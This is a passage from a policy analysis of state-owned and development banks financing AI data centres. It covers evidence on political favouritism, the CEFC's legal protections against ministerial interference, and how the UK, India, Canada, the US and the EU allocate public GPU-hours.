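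In *Public Ownership of Banks and Economic Growth*, Körner and Schnabel found that state ownership harmed growth only in countries where both the financial system and political institutions were weak. In highly developed countries, it had no effect or even a positive one. This conflicts with Andrianova and colleagues' theory that state banks are useful partly because institutions are weak.

The evidence gives little reason to think that owning a bank will slow national growth in Britain, Canada, Korea or the richer EU countries. But this evidence cannot rule out favouritism in a particular programme, because a fund could waste £1 billion on a minister's favourite company without any visible effect on GDP.

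The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Caetano Penna, whose categories of market failure Betermier uses, defend state banks on different grounds, arguing that they can create markets for new technologies as well as correct market failures. KfW's long support for renewable energy in Germany is one of their examples. A loan might help the borrower's suppliers and competitors to grow without raising the borrower's own profits, and Lazzarini and colleagues did not measure such effects.

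This is a fair criticism of studies that look only at the borrower, but a minister can use the same argument to defend almost any loan to a favoured company. A bank that claims to be creating a market should therefore state, before it lends, which other firms it expects to benefit and by when.

### How far the results apply to development banks

La Porta and colleagues included development banks in their data, but these accounted for only 5.3 of the 41.6 percentage points of state ownership in the average country in 1995, and the main results held without them. The cross-country debate is therefore mostly about commercial banks, and so are most of the loan studies.

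| Study | Lending it covers | Relevance to a public lender for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Khwaja and Mian | All corporate loans in Pakistan | Low: the favouritism was at state banks run for profit |
| Sapienza | Ordinary credit lines in Italy | Low: she excluded long-term, secured and subsidised loans |
| Dinç | All lending by large banks in 36 countries | Moderate: it shows when politicians are most tempted |
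| Carvalho | BNDES loans to manufacturers | High: a development bank negotiating large loans |
| Lazzarini and colleagues | BNDES finance for listed companies | High: large borrowers with other sources of money |

Khwaja and Mian offer some evidence that a social aim protects a state bank from political bias. They separated state banks with an explicit social aim, such as lending to farmers or small firms, from those meant to make a profit. The banks with a social aim had high default rates but showed no political bias. The reason is unclear, but their loans may have been too small to interest politicians, which would not be true of a loan for a data centre.

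The length of a development bank's loans creates another risk because, as Dinç points out, the cost of a politically motivated loan may not become apparent until it falls due. A minister who secures a 15-year loan for a favoured company will probably have left office by then.

The BNDES studies deserve the most weight, but they cover one bank in one country, where election campaigns relied on company money and the president could dismiss the bank's management. A bank with better legal protection might do better. But competent staff and very few bad loans are not enough to prevent capture, since BNDES had both.

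### The Reconstruction Finance Corporation

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the American body on which Omarova models her proposed investment authority, shows how favouritism can destroy a public lender. Congress created it in 1932 to lend to banks and railways during the Depression. Its president, Charles Dawes, resigned that June, and within weeks the corporation agreed to lend $90 million to his bank in Chicago. The loan may have been justified, because the bank's collapse might have brought down others, but it looked like a favour.

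The corporation kept lending after the Depression and the war, when its purpose was less clear. Its borrowers included a hotel in Miami Beach. A Senate subcommittee under J. William Fulbright began to examine its loans in 1950 and published a report called *Favoritism and Influence* in February 1951.

The senators described a group that used its connections to influence the corporation's directors, including a White House aide, Donald Dawson. Another member, Merl Young, had worked for the corporation as a loan examiner. He then took a job at Lustron, a steel-house maker that borrowed $37.5 million from the corporation and failed. A lawyer for firms seeking loans paid for a mink coat worth more than $9,000 for Young's wife, a White House stenographer. The subcommittee also criticised the directors for lending $15 million to an oil company, Texmass, against their staff's advice.

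President Truman called the report "asinine", but he replaced the five directors with a single administrator. Congress ended the corporation's lending in 1953. The inquiry focused on a few of the corporation's many thousands of loans. Those cases discredited the corporation, which had helped to finance the war, but they cannot show how common favouritism was.

### Solyndra and the rest of the portfolio

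In September 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a Californian maker of solar panels. Two years later the company went bankrupt. Its panels did not use silicon, which was an advantage until the price of silicon collapsed. A lender that relies on AI chips holding their value runs a similar risk.

Critics suspected that the loan to Solyndra was a political favour, because one of the company's major investors was the family foundation of George Kaiser, who had raised money for President Obama's campaign. Congressional investigators found emails in which White House staff pressed budget officials about the timing of their review, because the vice-president was due to announce the loan. They did not find proof that the loan was a reward for Kaiser, and Solyndra had applied for it under the previous administration.

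The decision to rescue the company is also open to criticism. In early 2011 Solyndra was running out of cash, and private investors, including the Kaiser foundation's investment arm, offered another $75 million. The department agreed that they would get this money back before taxpayers got theirs. It hoped to avoid a larger loss, but the concession left taxpayers worse off when Solyndra failed.

Solyndra was an exception in the department's portfolio. By autumn 2014 its loan programmes had committed $34.2 billion and lost about $780 million, or 2.3% of that amount. Solyndra accounted for about two-thirds of the losses. The carmaker Tesla borrowed $465 million and repaid it nine years early.

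The department had also received about $810 million in interest. Supporters said the programmes had made a profit, but they left out what the government paid to borrow the money. When Congress's auditors reviewed the portfolio in 2015, the department's own estimate of the lifetime cost to taxpayers was $2.2 billion.

The portfolio is good evidence that officials could judge most energy projects competently. It is weaker evidence against capture, because a lender can favour connected companies that repay their loans, as BNDES did. The emails about the announcement are more worrying than the loss, since any lender that backs new technology will have some failures.

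### What is different about AI compute

Politicians are less likely to use data centres to win votes than Brazilian politicians were to use factories, because data centres create few permanent jobs for the money invested. The two that DataVita is building in Scotland are expected to create about 100 permanent jobs, or £3 million of investment per job. Some voters also oppose data centres near their homes.

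Politicians have more to gain from announcing a large data centre than from how well it is used. A minister can present it as proof that the country is keeping up in AI, and open it long before anyone knows whether the chips will be busy. Political pressure is therefore most likely to affect a project's date and size. A minister may also prefer one huge site to several smaller ones that would serve users better.

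Compute programmes make few, very large loans, so a single favour can be worth a great deal. The small number of deals also makes favouritism hard to prove. Carvalho had about 40,000 observations of large firms, whereas a development bank might back only ten data centres. If the government's allies ran half the country's regions and politics played no part in the lending, seven or more of the ten would still end up in allied regions about 17% of the time.

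Industry capture is probably the greater danger. Few domestic companies can run a large data centre, and a government that wants one quickly may have only one serious bidder, as Korea did for its national computing centre. That bidder can ask for better terms. It can also describe itself as a national champion and its expansion as a gain in sovereignty. Korea's low-interest loan to Naver, which could probably have borrowed elsewhere, resembles the BNDES loans that mainly cut large firms' interest costs.

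Chip suppliers have a different interest. Nvidia can sell to almost any borrower, so it gains more from a bigger programme than from a loan to a particular firm. It would also gain from technical rules that suit its products, such as a tender requirement for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which excludes other suppliers without naming them. Domestic chip designers can benefit from tender rules too, as they would have from Korea's original requirement that half the national centre's chips be Korean.

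One advantage of compute over most infrastructure is that bad loans come to light sooner. A bad loan for a bridge can stay hidden for decades. Chips lose their value within a few years, so if a favoured company's data centre stands half empty, this will show in its revenue while the people who approved the loan may still be in their jobs.

### Warning signs

Outsiders rarely see a minister influence a bank's decisions, but they can look for the patterns that such influence would leave. Each pattern can also have an innocent explanation.

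| Warning sign | What to measure | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lending rises before elections | Approvals in the two years before a vote, compared with other years and with private lenders | The programme is new and still growing |
| Allied regions do better | The share of applications that succeed in each region | Those regions have more spare electricity |
| Borrowers have political ties | Directors, major shareholders and donors who appear in party or election records | Large firms give to every party |
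| Strong firms get cheap loans | The interest rate, compared with the firm's recent bonds and bank loans | The public loan is longer or riskier |
| Ministers announce deals early | Days between the announcement and the final credit decision | The minister said that the deal was conditional |
| The bank hardly ever refuses | Refusals, and loans approved against staff advice | Staff reject weak projects at an earlier stage |
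| Terms soften after signing | Delayed repayments, debt turned into shares, or other lenders moving ahead of the bank | A rescue will recover more than a bankruptcy |
| A few firms get most of the money | The shares of lending that go to the five largest borrowers and to each chip supplier | No other firm can do the work |

A low default rate is not evidence that a bank is independent, because it may mean either that the bank judges risk well or that it lends to powerful companies that never needed its help. It is more useful to compare the bank's interest rates with those of private lenders, and to check whether borrowers invested more than similar firms that did not get a loan.

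Several signs of capture together are much more informative than one. Korea's National Growth Fund already shows two: its committee's unbroken run of approvals and the alleged conflicts of interest. These are a reason to investigate but do not prove capture.

The next Korean parliamentary election is due in April 2028. If politicians steer the fund as they steered BNDES, its lending should start to shift in 2026 and 2027. A rise in total lending would be weak evidence of this, because the government already planned to spend more on AI in 2027. A better test would be whether projects in closely contested districts became more likely to win approval than similar projects elsewhere. That test requires a list of the projects the fund turned down.

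## Writing rules that keep lending decisions independent

The law that sets up a development bank can make political steering harder from the start, whereas a list of rejected projects reveals it only after the loans have gone out. Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC) is one of the best tests of such legal rules. It was barely a year old in September 2013, when a government that wanted to close it took office. It is still lending, and committed a record A$9.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia's CEFC commits record AU$9.1 billion in FY26*.

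### Who writes the mandate

The act that created the CEFC requires two ministers to write the corporation's mandate (Parliament of Australia, 2012). They can set policy on risk, returns, guarantees and eligible technologies. They must first send the board a draft, and if the board replies in time, they must present its reply to both houses of Parliament with the final version.

Britain has a similar division of labour. The Treasury publishes a statement of priorities for the National Wealth Fund, and the *UK Infrastructure Bank Act 2023*, named after the Fund's predecessor, requires the Fund to "act in accordance with strategic plans which reflect the Treasury's statement". In Germany, the federal law that governs KfW lists the bank's purposes, so a minister needs a vote in parliament to change them. That is slower, but the list is broad and already includes infrastructure and technical progress,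 so KfW could probably finance AI compute without an amendment.

A minister can do a lot of damage with a general mandate. In 2013 Banking Day's *Hobbling the CEFC easy to do* pointed out that the new treasurer, Joe Hockey, could set the corporation a target return so high that no clean energy company would want its loans, so he did not need to abolish it. By February 2015 the target was 4 to 5 percentage points above the government's five-year bond rate. The corporation's chair, Jillian Broadbent, objected that meeting it would require "out-of-market returns". Her letter to ministers, Broadbent (2015), is public because of the rule about the board's replies.

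The target may have been less restrictive than it sounded. *Opening Statement by Ms Jillian Broadbent AO* (Broadbent, 2013) had told senators that the corporation's investments yielded 7.33% on average, 4.2 points above the bond rate. But that yield did not allow for later defaults, and the loan portfolio was still small and new. RenewEconomy's *Labor reverses Coalition changes to CEFC mandate* reported that a Labor government later cut the target to 2 to 3 points above the bond rate.

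A bank's return target partly determines who uses the compute it finances. If the bond rate is 4%, a target 4 to 5 points above it means earning 8% to 9%. A data centre leased to a large cloud company might pay that, but a university cluster that can afford 6% would pull down the average. A minister who raises the target therefore shifts lending towards commercial tenants, even without mentioning universities. The law should require ministers to publish their reasons for a new target and the kinds of borrower they expect it to exclude.

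### Who appoints and removes the board

The two ministers also appoint the CEFC's board. They can choose only people with substantial experience in at least one of nine fields, such as banking, engineering or law, and cannot choose federal employees. They can dismiss a member for misbehaviour, incapacity, bankruptcy, repeated absence or performance that has been "unsatisfactory for a significant period". The last ground protects members least because ministers judge the performance themselves, but members are still much better protected than at Brazil's BNDES. The board can remove the CEFC's chief executive, whom it chooses after consulting the ministers.

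A minister can replace most of a board without dismissing anyone, by waiting for members' terms to end. Board members serve for up to five years. If a board has seven members whose five-year terms end at regular intervals, about four seats will come up during a three-year Australian parliament, which is a majority. With seven-year terms, only three would. Britain and Canada, where a parliament can last five years, would need terms of about twelve years to get the same protection.

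Few people would accept a twelve-year term, so giving somebody else a say in appointments is more practical. Omarova proposes that the president appoint the board of her National Investment Authority with the approval of Congress. Directors should also serve only one term, because a director who hopes for a second has a reason not to annoy the people who grant it. In 2026 the UK Government's *Non-Executive Directors of the National Wealth Fund reappointed* announced new terms for several of the Fund's directors, one of them for four years. There is no sign that this affected any loan.

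KfW has politicians on its supervisory board. The 37 directors include representatives of the federal government, the states and various economic and social groups, and the chair alternates each year between the finance and economics ministries. A separate executive board, whose members are chosen for their expertise and serve fixed terms, runs the bank day to day. A minister who wants a favour has to ask for it in front of directors who represent many other interests.

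### Can a minister order a particular deal?

The clearest rule is section 65 of the CEFC's act, which bars ministers from giving a direction that is meant or likely to make the board, "directly or indirectly", accept or reject a particular investment. The word "indirectly" covers a direction that names no company but that only one company could satisfy. Because the rule also covers rejections, a minister could not use the mandate to block a data centre that local voters dislike. Australia used the same rule for its National Reconstruction Fund Corporation, which has already invested in a cloud company. In the corporation's latest mandate, the Australian Government (2026) confirmed that the corporation makes individual investment decisions independently.

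The rule gives much less protection to whole classes of investment. In June 2015 ministers sent the CEFC a draft mandate that would have stopped it from investing in wind farms and small-scale solar. The finance minister, Mathias Cormann, argued that the corporation should support new technologies and leave mature ones to the market, according to SBS's *Abbott defends decision to stop investment in wind, solar energy*. The Conversation's *The government should keep its hands off clean energy finance* argued that the draft might break the law. It probably didn't breach section 65, because the act also lets ministers decide which technologies qualify. A ban that conflicted with the act's purpose would have been easier to challenge.

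No court had to decide the matter, because in December the Australian Government's *Clean Energy Finance Corporation Investment Mandate Direction 2015 (No.2)* replaced the ban with a requirement to "include a focus on" emerging technologies. The board's resistance may have helped, but Australia had also changed its prime minister in September.

Cormann's argument was respectable, whatever his motives. A minister might similarly tell a bank to stop financing data centres leased to giant cloud companies because private lenders will fund them. Ministers should be able to make that kind of choice, provided the same rule applies to every applicant.

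British ministers have more power over the National Wealth Fund. The Treasury can give it a "specific or general direction" about how to deliver its objectives, and the Fund must comply. The act has no equivalent of section 65, so a specific direction could perhaps cover a single deal. The Treasury must consult the directors first and publish the direction. According to a UK Parliament memorandum on the bill, these powers would give ministers "some scope" to steer the bank's operations.

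Publication deters a minister who would be embarrassed by the order, but it applies only to formal directions, and the Treasury can also influence the National Wealth Fund in less visible ways. It approves the Fund's risk rules every year, according to the Fund's *Risk Management Framework* (2026). The Treasury and the Fund have also agreed financial controls, set out in a document that "is not published", as a minister told Parliament in May 2026 (Parallel Parliament). There may be good commercial reasons to keep parts of it confidential, but outsiders need to know which deals require the Treasury's consent, because a minister who can refuse consent can bargain over the deal.

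At first, the Canada Infrastructure Bank could invest only in projects named in its corporate plan, which needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. It made one commitment between 2017 and 2020. After the government let it choose its own investments, it made 78 by 2024, worth more than C$12 billion, according to Betermier. Some of that increase would have happened anyway as the new bank hired staff and found projects, and the bank supported Betermier's study. Even so, a lender that needs ministers' approval for each data centre will be slow, and the chips it planned to buy may be out of date by the time it gets approval.

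KfW is the most open about political deals. The federal government can order it to buy shares in a company "because the Federal Republic of Germany has a state interest in them", and KfW reports these purchases as "mandated transactions", separately from its own choices. In 2018, for example, KfW bought 20% of the electricity grid operator 50Hertz on the government's behalf after a Chinese state company tried to buy the stake.

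A compute bank could combine the German and Australian rules. Ministers would have no power over its ordinary lending. If the bank refused to finance a data centre that ministers wanted, they could order it to do so through a separate account. They would have to publish the order, and their own ministry's budget would cover any loss. The bank should also keep a public record of every contact from a minister's office about a named project, because most pressure will come by telephone.

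### Where the capital comes from

A minister who cannot order a loan may still be able to cut off the lender's money. Australia's Parliament prevented this by writing the Clean Energy Finance Corporation's capital into its founding act, which provided A$2 billion on 1 July each year from 2013 to 2017. Parliament added A$11.5 billion in 2023. When the corporation needs money for its commitments, it asks a minister, who must authorise the payment if the request follows the agreed procedure.

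The National Wealth Fund depends more on the Treasury's goodwill. In a "keep well" agreement, HM Treasury (2026) promises that the Fund will have enough money to meet its payment obligations. This protects the banks financing the DataVita data centres if they have to claim on the Fund's guarantee, but the Treasury does not promise the Fund any money for its next deal.

KfW sells bonds, so it does not need to ask for a budget every year, but the federal guarantee behind those bonds gives the government a good reason to watch what KfW does with the money. Under Omarova's proposal, the United States would not directly guarantee her authority's bonds, partly to limit political interference. The authority could instead turn to the central bank when it needed cash, and to the Treasury in an emergency. Even with that support, investors would probably demand more interest than they would on guaranteed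 bonds, which would make it harder to finance users who pay little.

For compute, a fixed five-year schedule of public capital is a sensible compromise. Five years is longer than most ministers stay in office and covers about one generation of chips. Parliament can then decide whether the first generation was worth replacing.

### Who may judge a project

Independence from ministers is of little use if the people who assess a data centre have an interest in it. CEFC directors with a conflict of interest may have to leave the meeting, and the act lets the remaining members decide. Such conflicts could be common in AI compute, because many people who understand the business have worked for a chipmaker or cloud company, or own shares in one.

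The EU has written more detailed rules for its AI gigafactories. In Article 12b(19), the Council of the European Union gives the choice of consortium to EuroHPC's governing board. Two outside bodies assess the bids:

- "a panel of independent experts", who help to judge such things as technical quality, energy efficiency and the likely benefit to European AI;
- "an accredited financial institution", which carries out due diligence, meaning a detailed check of whether the business plan is realistic.

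Separating these tasks is a good idea, since a computer scientist may not notice that a revenue forecast is absurd. But the experts only advise the governing board, and Article 12b does not oblige it to follow their ranking. The board represents the EU and the participating countries, some of which have promised money to projects within their borders. The board should publish the experts' scores, and its reasons whenever it chooses a project that scored lower than a rejected one.

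The rules also allow a technology supplier to join a consortium. Suppose a chipmaker owns 10% of a gigafactory and sells it €2 billion of chips. If it persuades the consortium to pay 5% too much, it earns an extra €100 million from the sale and loses about €10 million as a shareholder. The other owners lose €90 million, so they have a strong reason to object, unless they fear that objecting would mean a longer wait for scarce chips.

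Article 12b requires a consortium to choose its suppliers by fair and open criteria only if none of its members is a supplier. When a supplier is a member, the protection is Article 12b(17)(h), which requires the hosting agreement, the contract between EuroHPC and the gigafactory, to contain "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards". The regulation does not define these safeguards, so their strength depends on what EuroHPC negotiates. At a minimum, the supplier should have no vote on purchases of its own products and no access to competitors' offers. EuroHPC can also agree framework contracts for AI chips, which consortia may use. The prices in those contracts would show whether a supplier was overcharging its own consortium.

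### Surviving a change of government or a sale

The attempt to close the CEFC began almost as soon as the government changed. Hockey told the corporation to "suspend operations and cease making payments", according to The Guardian's *Clean Energy Finance Corporation could sue over Coalition shutdown*. The corporation had legal advice that ministers could not end its work by executive order, because Parliament had created it and given it a duty to invest.

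The government therefore needed a new law to abolish the corporation. The Senate rejected the bill in December 2013 and again in June 2014, the second time by 35 votes to 28, according to The Canberra Times' *Labor, Greens challenge Tony Abbott to call double dissolution election*. The corporation's portfolio grew from A$536 million to about A$700 million in the seven months before the second vote, judging by Broadbent's evidence to the Senate and CEFC's *The future of the Clean Energy Finance Corporation* (2014).

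The law gave the corporation time, but the corporation would not have survived if the government had controlled the Senate. The long threat also weakened confidence in the corporation. As late as autumn 2015, Broadbent told senators that some people in the industry still thought it was "going", according to SBS's *Confusion about clean energy agency*. A data centre developer who believed that would probably look for another lender.

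A government can also give up a public bank by selling it. In 2017 the UK sold its five-year-old Green Investment Bank to the Australian bank Macquarie in a deal worth £2.3 billion. The law had protected the bank's environmental purposes, but Parliament repealed that protection before the sale so that the bank's debts would no longer count as public. In its place, a separate company received a special share that let its independent trustees veto any change to the green purposes in the bank's articles of association.

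That share could stop the new owner from turning the bank into a lender to coal mines, but it could not make the bank lend any particular amount or lend in Britain. Macquarie said it would aim for £3 billion of green investment over three years, but the trustees could not enforce this. In 2021 the government set up another public lender, the UK Infrastructure Bank.

The EU's rule for gigafactories is somewhat stronger. Under Article 12b(18), a body representing the Commission and the countries that paid must approve a change of ultimate ownership, a move of critical assets outside the EU or a significant change of purpose. Those vetoes can stop a harmful sale, but they do not oblige a new owner to buy new chips. A government selling a compute company should therefore use a contract that requires every later owner to supply a fixed number of GPU-hours each year and lets the government buy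 the company back if the owner fails to do so.

### A data centre in a marginal constituency

Suppose a minister wants a £300 million data centre in a coastal town where the governing party won by 400 votes. The bank's staff prefer another site. The table applies Australian-style rules to what the minister might try:

| What the minister does | What the bank can do |
|---|---|
| Orders the bank to lend | Refuse, because the order is unlawful |
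| Changes the mandate to favour "coastal towns with a closed power station" | Refuse if only one project fits; object publicly if several do |
| Telephones the chief executive | Record the call, if the law requires a record |
| Hints that the chair will not get another term | Very little, unless directors serve only one term |
| Delays the bank's next payment | Claim the money that parliament has already set aside |
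| Gives the town special status that makes data centres cheaper there | Nothing |

British ministers already have the last of these powers. They designate AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning permission and electricity. They named the first, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025, before inviting bids from other areas. Ministers had already chosen Lanarkshire as a zone when the National Wealth Fund decided to guarantee the loans for DataVita's data centres there. They announced the zone in January 2026, and the Fund guaranteed the loans seven months later.

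Zone status can change the result of an honest assessment. Suppose the minister's site would cost £330 million to build on, because it needs a new grid connection, and the other site £300 million. If zone status brings the minister's site the discount of £24 per megawatt-hour that Lanarkshire could receive, a 50-megawatt data centre running constantly would save about £10.5 million a year there, or £53 million over five years. The minister's site would then look £23 million cheaper over that period, and the bank's staff would be right to recommend it as the safer loan, although it costs £30 million more to build.

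This does not mean that Lanarkshire was a political favour. Data centres need land and a lot of power, which rules out most places, and a discount in Scotland may partly reflect a real saving if the data centre uses wind power that the grid cannot carry south. But the Fund's independence is not evidence that the site was a good choice. Anyone checking for political influence has to examine how the zones were selected, just as in Korea they have to examine the government's list of megaprojects.

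The same kind of rules should therefore apply to sites. Before ministers choose, the grid operator and an independent panel could rank the candidates by the full cost of supplying a GPU-hour, excluding any special discounts. Ministers could still pick a lower-ranked town to help its economy, but they would have to give that reason and publish the extra cost. The bank should be free to finance data centres outside the zones, and should calculate how each project inside a zone would compare without its special benefits.

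### Does independence shut out voters?

Some of the biggest questions about public compute are political. Voters may reasonably disagree about whether to put data centres in poorer regions, let foreign companies run them or use scarce electricity for AI at all. If an independent board decides these questions, people who dislike its decisions cannot vote it out.

The CEFC is an awkward case for defenders of independence. The government elected in 2013 wanted to abolish it, and Hockey accused the senators who refused of "defying" the voters. He had a point, because voters had chosen most of those senators at earlier elections. But once the Senate had rejected the bill twice, the constitution allowed the government to seek an election for both houses, as Pyburne (2014) explained to members of parliament in *Bills Digest no. 54 2013–14*. The government never held one over the CEFC. The act left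 the corporation under democratic control. Ministers needed Parliament's agreement to close it but could change its targets and priorities on their own.

A more serious worry is that excluding politicians from lending decisions may give industry more influence over them. A board of financiers will tend to see a data centre much as its borrowers do. Omarova observes that conservatives criticise public investment bodies as too political, while progressives think private interests capture them too easily. Both criticisms can be true of the same bank, so a compute bank's board should include people who represent users, such as a university research director, as well as people who know how to lend.

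Ministers can reasonably decide anything they can write as a general rule before they know who will apply. They can set the share of lending for poorer regions, the limit on foreign ownership and the number of GPU-hours for universities, and the bank then chooses the projects. This works well in a large market. In a country with only two companies able to run a large data centre, almost any rule about size or ownership will favour one of them, and the minister will know which. A small country should therefore have an independent body check how each new rule would affect the likely bidders and publish the result before the rule takes effect.

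## Deciding who gets the computing time

Once ministers have set the number of GPU-hours for universities or start-ups, someone has to choose which universities and start-ups get them. A bank judges borrowers on how likely they are to repay, and can approve every sound applicant while its money lasts. An agency that allocates computing time judges users on the merit of their work, their need or the benefit to the public, and these criteria can favour different applicants. For example, the country's best physicist may already have plenty of chips, while a hospital with a simpler project has none.

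Applicants for computing time also compete directly, since an hour that one team uses is unavailable to the others. Unused hours can't be saved for later. If 5,000 GPUs sit idle for a 30-day month while a committee deliberates, 3.6 million GPU-hours are lost.

### Six methods and how applicants game them

| Method | What it rewards | How applicants can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Work that other experts rate highly | Promise too much; rely on friendly reviewers |
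| Ministerial priority | Work that fits the government's stated aims | Relabel an old project with this year's theme |
| Quotas | Belonging to a chosen group | Apply through a small subsidiary |
| Fixed price | Ability to pay | Buy cheap hours and resell them |
| Auction | Ability to pay the most | Agree with rivals to bid low |
| First come, first served | Speed and inside knowledge | File early for hours they may not need |

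The last column lists temptations but doesn't show how often applicants give in to them. Some have simple remedies. An agency can count a parent company's staff when it decides whether a firm is small, and it can ban the resale of computing time.

First come, first served suits small requests. At £2 an hour, 500 GPU-hours are worth £1,000, and having a panel of professors review the request could easily cost more. For large requests, most schemes combine methods, such as setting a quota for each group and reviewing applications within it.

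### Britain's big bets

The UK's AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers for AI, which the government plans to expand twenty-fold by 2030. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by the science and technology ministry (DSIT), criticises British public computing for having put keeping the machines busy ahead of what users achieved with them. The ministry's new principles include "Big bets over small wins" and "Inclusivity, but not equality".

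Concentrating the hours makes sense for training large models, because a hundred teams with 1% of a machine each may all have too little. But reviewers have to pick the winners before the work starts, and they will probably favour people they have heard of. The roadmap partly deals with this through three tracks:

- general use, for short projects by academic, public and industrial users;
- calls for research on set themes, such as nuclear fusion or medicine;
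- reserved capacity for the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangers, and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.

The institute and the unit each allocate their own capacity. The roadmap does not say how much of the machine each track gets, although that may matter more to a newcomer than the quality of the review.

In three months, start-ups sent the unit's fund over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The average request was about 335,000 hours, enough to run 38 chips for a year. The fund responded by doubling the computing time for start-ups it supports, but it did not publish the number of hours, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants will miss out.

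Requests are weak evidence of need when applicants expect to pay little or nothing. At a conference in February 2026, the technology executive Shikoh Gitau estimated that all of Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). A couple of hundred applicants to the British fund requested 27 times that. The comparison is imperfect because Gitau was estimating needs rather than requests, and founders who want to train frontier models do need a lot. Still, an agency should give applicants a small test allocation first and base the full one on what their programs use.

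### India's cheap chips

India buys its public computing time from private suppliers. Its AI mission has brought in more than 38,000 GPUs, which start-ups and researchers can use for about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. By August 2026 the government had approved subsidised computing time for 237 projects, a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026)).

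The total of 9.3 million hours is surprisingly small, since all 38,000 chips running constantly would supply it in about ten days. But it may leave out the 20 Indian AI models the government chose to support, including 12 large ones that probably need the most computing time. Some of the chips may also not have been running yet. The suppliers can also look for other customers. In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the 14 companies that had won bids to supply the mission would probably turn to buyers worldwide.

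In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) objects that compute takes over 40% of the mission's budget even though its price is falling without subsidy. He would rather spend the money on data, especially in India's many languages. A falling price does not help a team that cannot find chips this year, and some companies say they can't. But if 237 projects need only ten days of the pool's capacity, a chip shortage probably isn't holding most Indian teams back.

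India has also tried to get something in return for subsidised computing time. In June 2026 the government was set to take 1–2% of the start-up Sarvam through convertible instruments, which can turn into shares later, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15–30 million.

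In November Sarvam announced a service for running open models, several of them Chinese. Critics asked whether a company with preferential access to public GPUs should build a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call the question legitimate in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, but they put more blame on a policy that picks companies without building an industry around them. An agency can avoid some of this trouble by giving computing hours to a named project with a stated result, so that everyone can see whether the company delivered it. Government ownership of shares in the company works against this, because the government then profits from whatever the company can sell.

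### Canada and the United States

Canada plans to have one organisation run its public supercomputer and another choose its users. The industry department (ISED) is offering up to about C$890 million over seven years to build and operate the machine, according to its *Program guide*. Only universities, non-profits and consortia led by either could apply, and applications closed on 1 June 2026. The second organisation will handle "resource allocation", training and technical help.

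The separation is incomplete because the builder still schedules when each approved job runs. It must also plan for access by companies, perhaps for a fee that helps pay for new chips. Charging companies would give the builder a reason to keep researchers waiting, so its contract should set a maximum waiting time for research jobs.

Canada also subsidises commercial computing time through its AI Compute Access Fund, which now has C$1 billion. Riehl (2026) reports in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund* that the fund has committed more than C$118 million to 89 companies, an average of about C$1.3 million each. Because companies pay part of the bill, they have less reason to ask for hours they do not need.

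Since November 2026 the fund has covered up to 80% of the cost if the provider is Canadian-owned and up to 50% otherwise. At those maximum rates, a company pays 20 cents of each dollar charged by a Canadian provider and 50 cents of each dollar charged by a foreign one. The Canadian provider could therefore charge two and a half times as much before the company would save money by switching to a foreign one. Under the previous rate of 67%, the limit was about one and a half times. The change may help Canadian providers grow, but they could also absorb some of the subsidy by raising prices, so the government should compare their prices with foreign ones before it pays.

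To apply, a company must already have an agreement with a provider and either have revenue or have raised a sizeable round of investment. This is an easy way to screen out weak applicants, but it also excludes any start-up that no provider will serve.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026). The National Science Foundation is now making it permanent, although no law specifically establishes it yet. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would do so.

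The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing time and other resources in its first two and a half years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*). That count does not show how many hours each received. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run a new operations centre for $35 million over five years. The centre will take over allocation from the NAIRR pilot but will not buy hardware (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*).

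The American centre therefore has no data centre revenue to protect when it chooses users. But it can hand out only what others contribute. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and a company may offer less when paying customers want all its chips. The centre will also train and support users, which fits Davies and Vipra's advice to provide more than chips so that a wide range of organisations can benefit.

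| Scheme | Who supplies the computing time | Who chooses the users | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Public supercomputers, with commercial cloud planned | Three tracks; two public bodies allocate their own share | 67 million hours requested by start-ups in three months |
| India's AI mission | Private suppliers | The government | 9.3 million hours approved for 237 projects |
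| Canada's supercomputer | A university or non-profit | A separate service organisation | About C$890 million; not yet built |
| US NAIRR | Federal, academic and private partners | An operations centre without its own chips | About 900 teams in two and a half years |

### Who pays nothing under the EU rules

The EU has written more of its allocation policy into law than these four countries have. The Council of the European Union's rules for AI gigafactories cover the computing time that the Union receives in proportion to its funding. Each member state separately agrees the terms for its own share with EuroHPC.

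Article 12b(14) lets EuroHPC's governing board set the conditions for using the Union's computing time. The board also writes rules for projects that the Union considers strategic and for those related to security. The regulation does not define a strategic project or cap the hours such projects can take, so the board could use this power to favour almost anyone. The board should publish a limit on those hours before the first gigafactory opens.

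Article 12b(15) restricts access to users in member states and in countries associated with certain EU programmes. The computing time is free for:

- public bodies;
- companies doing research that one of three EU programmes funds;
- companies whose proposals earned a Seal of Excellence, a label for good proposals that the EU could not afford to fund;
- small and medium-sized firms and fast-growing "scale-ups", for their own innovation.

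Public bodies can qualify for free gigafactory time without doing research, so a tax office could use it to run a chatbot. The board must also reserve some capacity for EU-funded research, with guaranteed availability and priority in the queue. The Union may also give free time to projects that build open frontier models, and it chooses these projects through an open competition.

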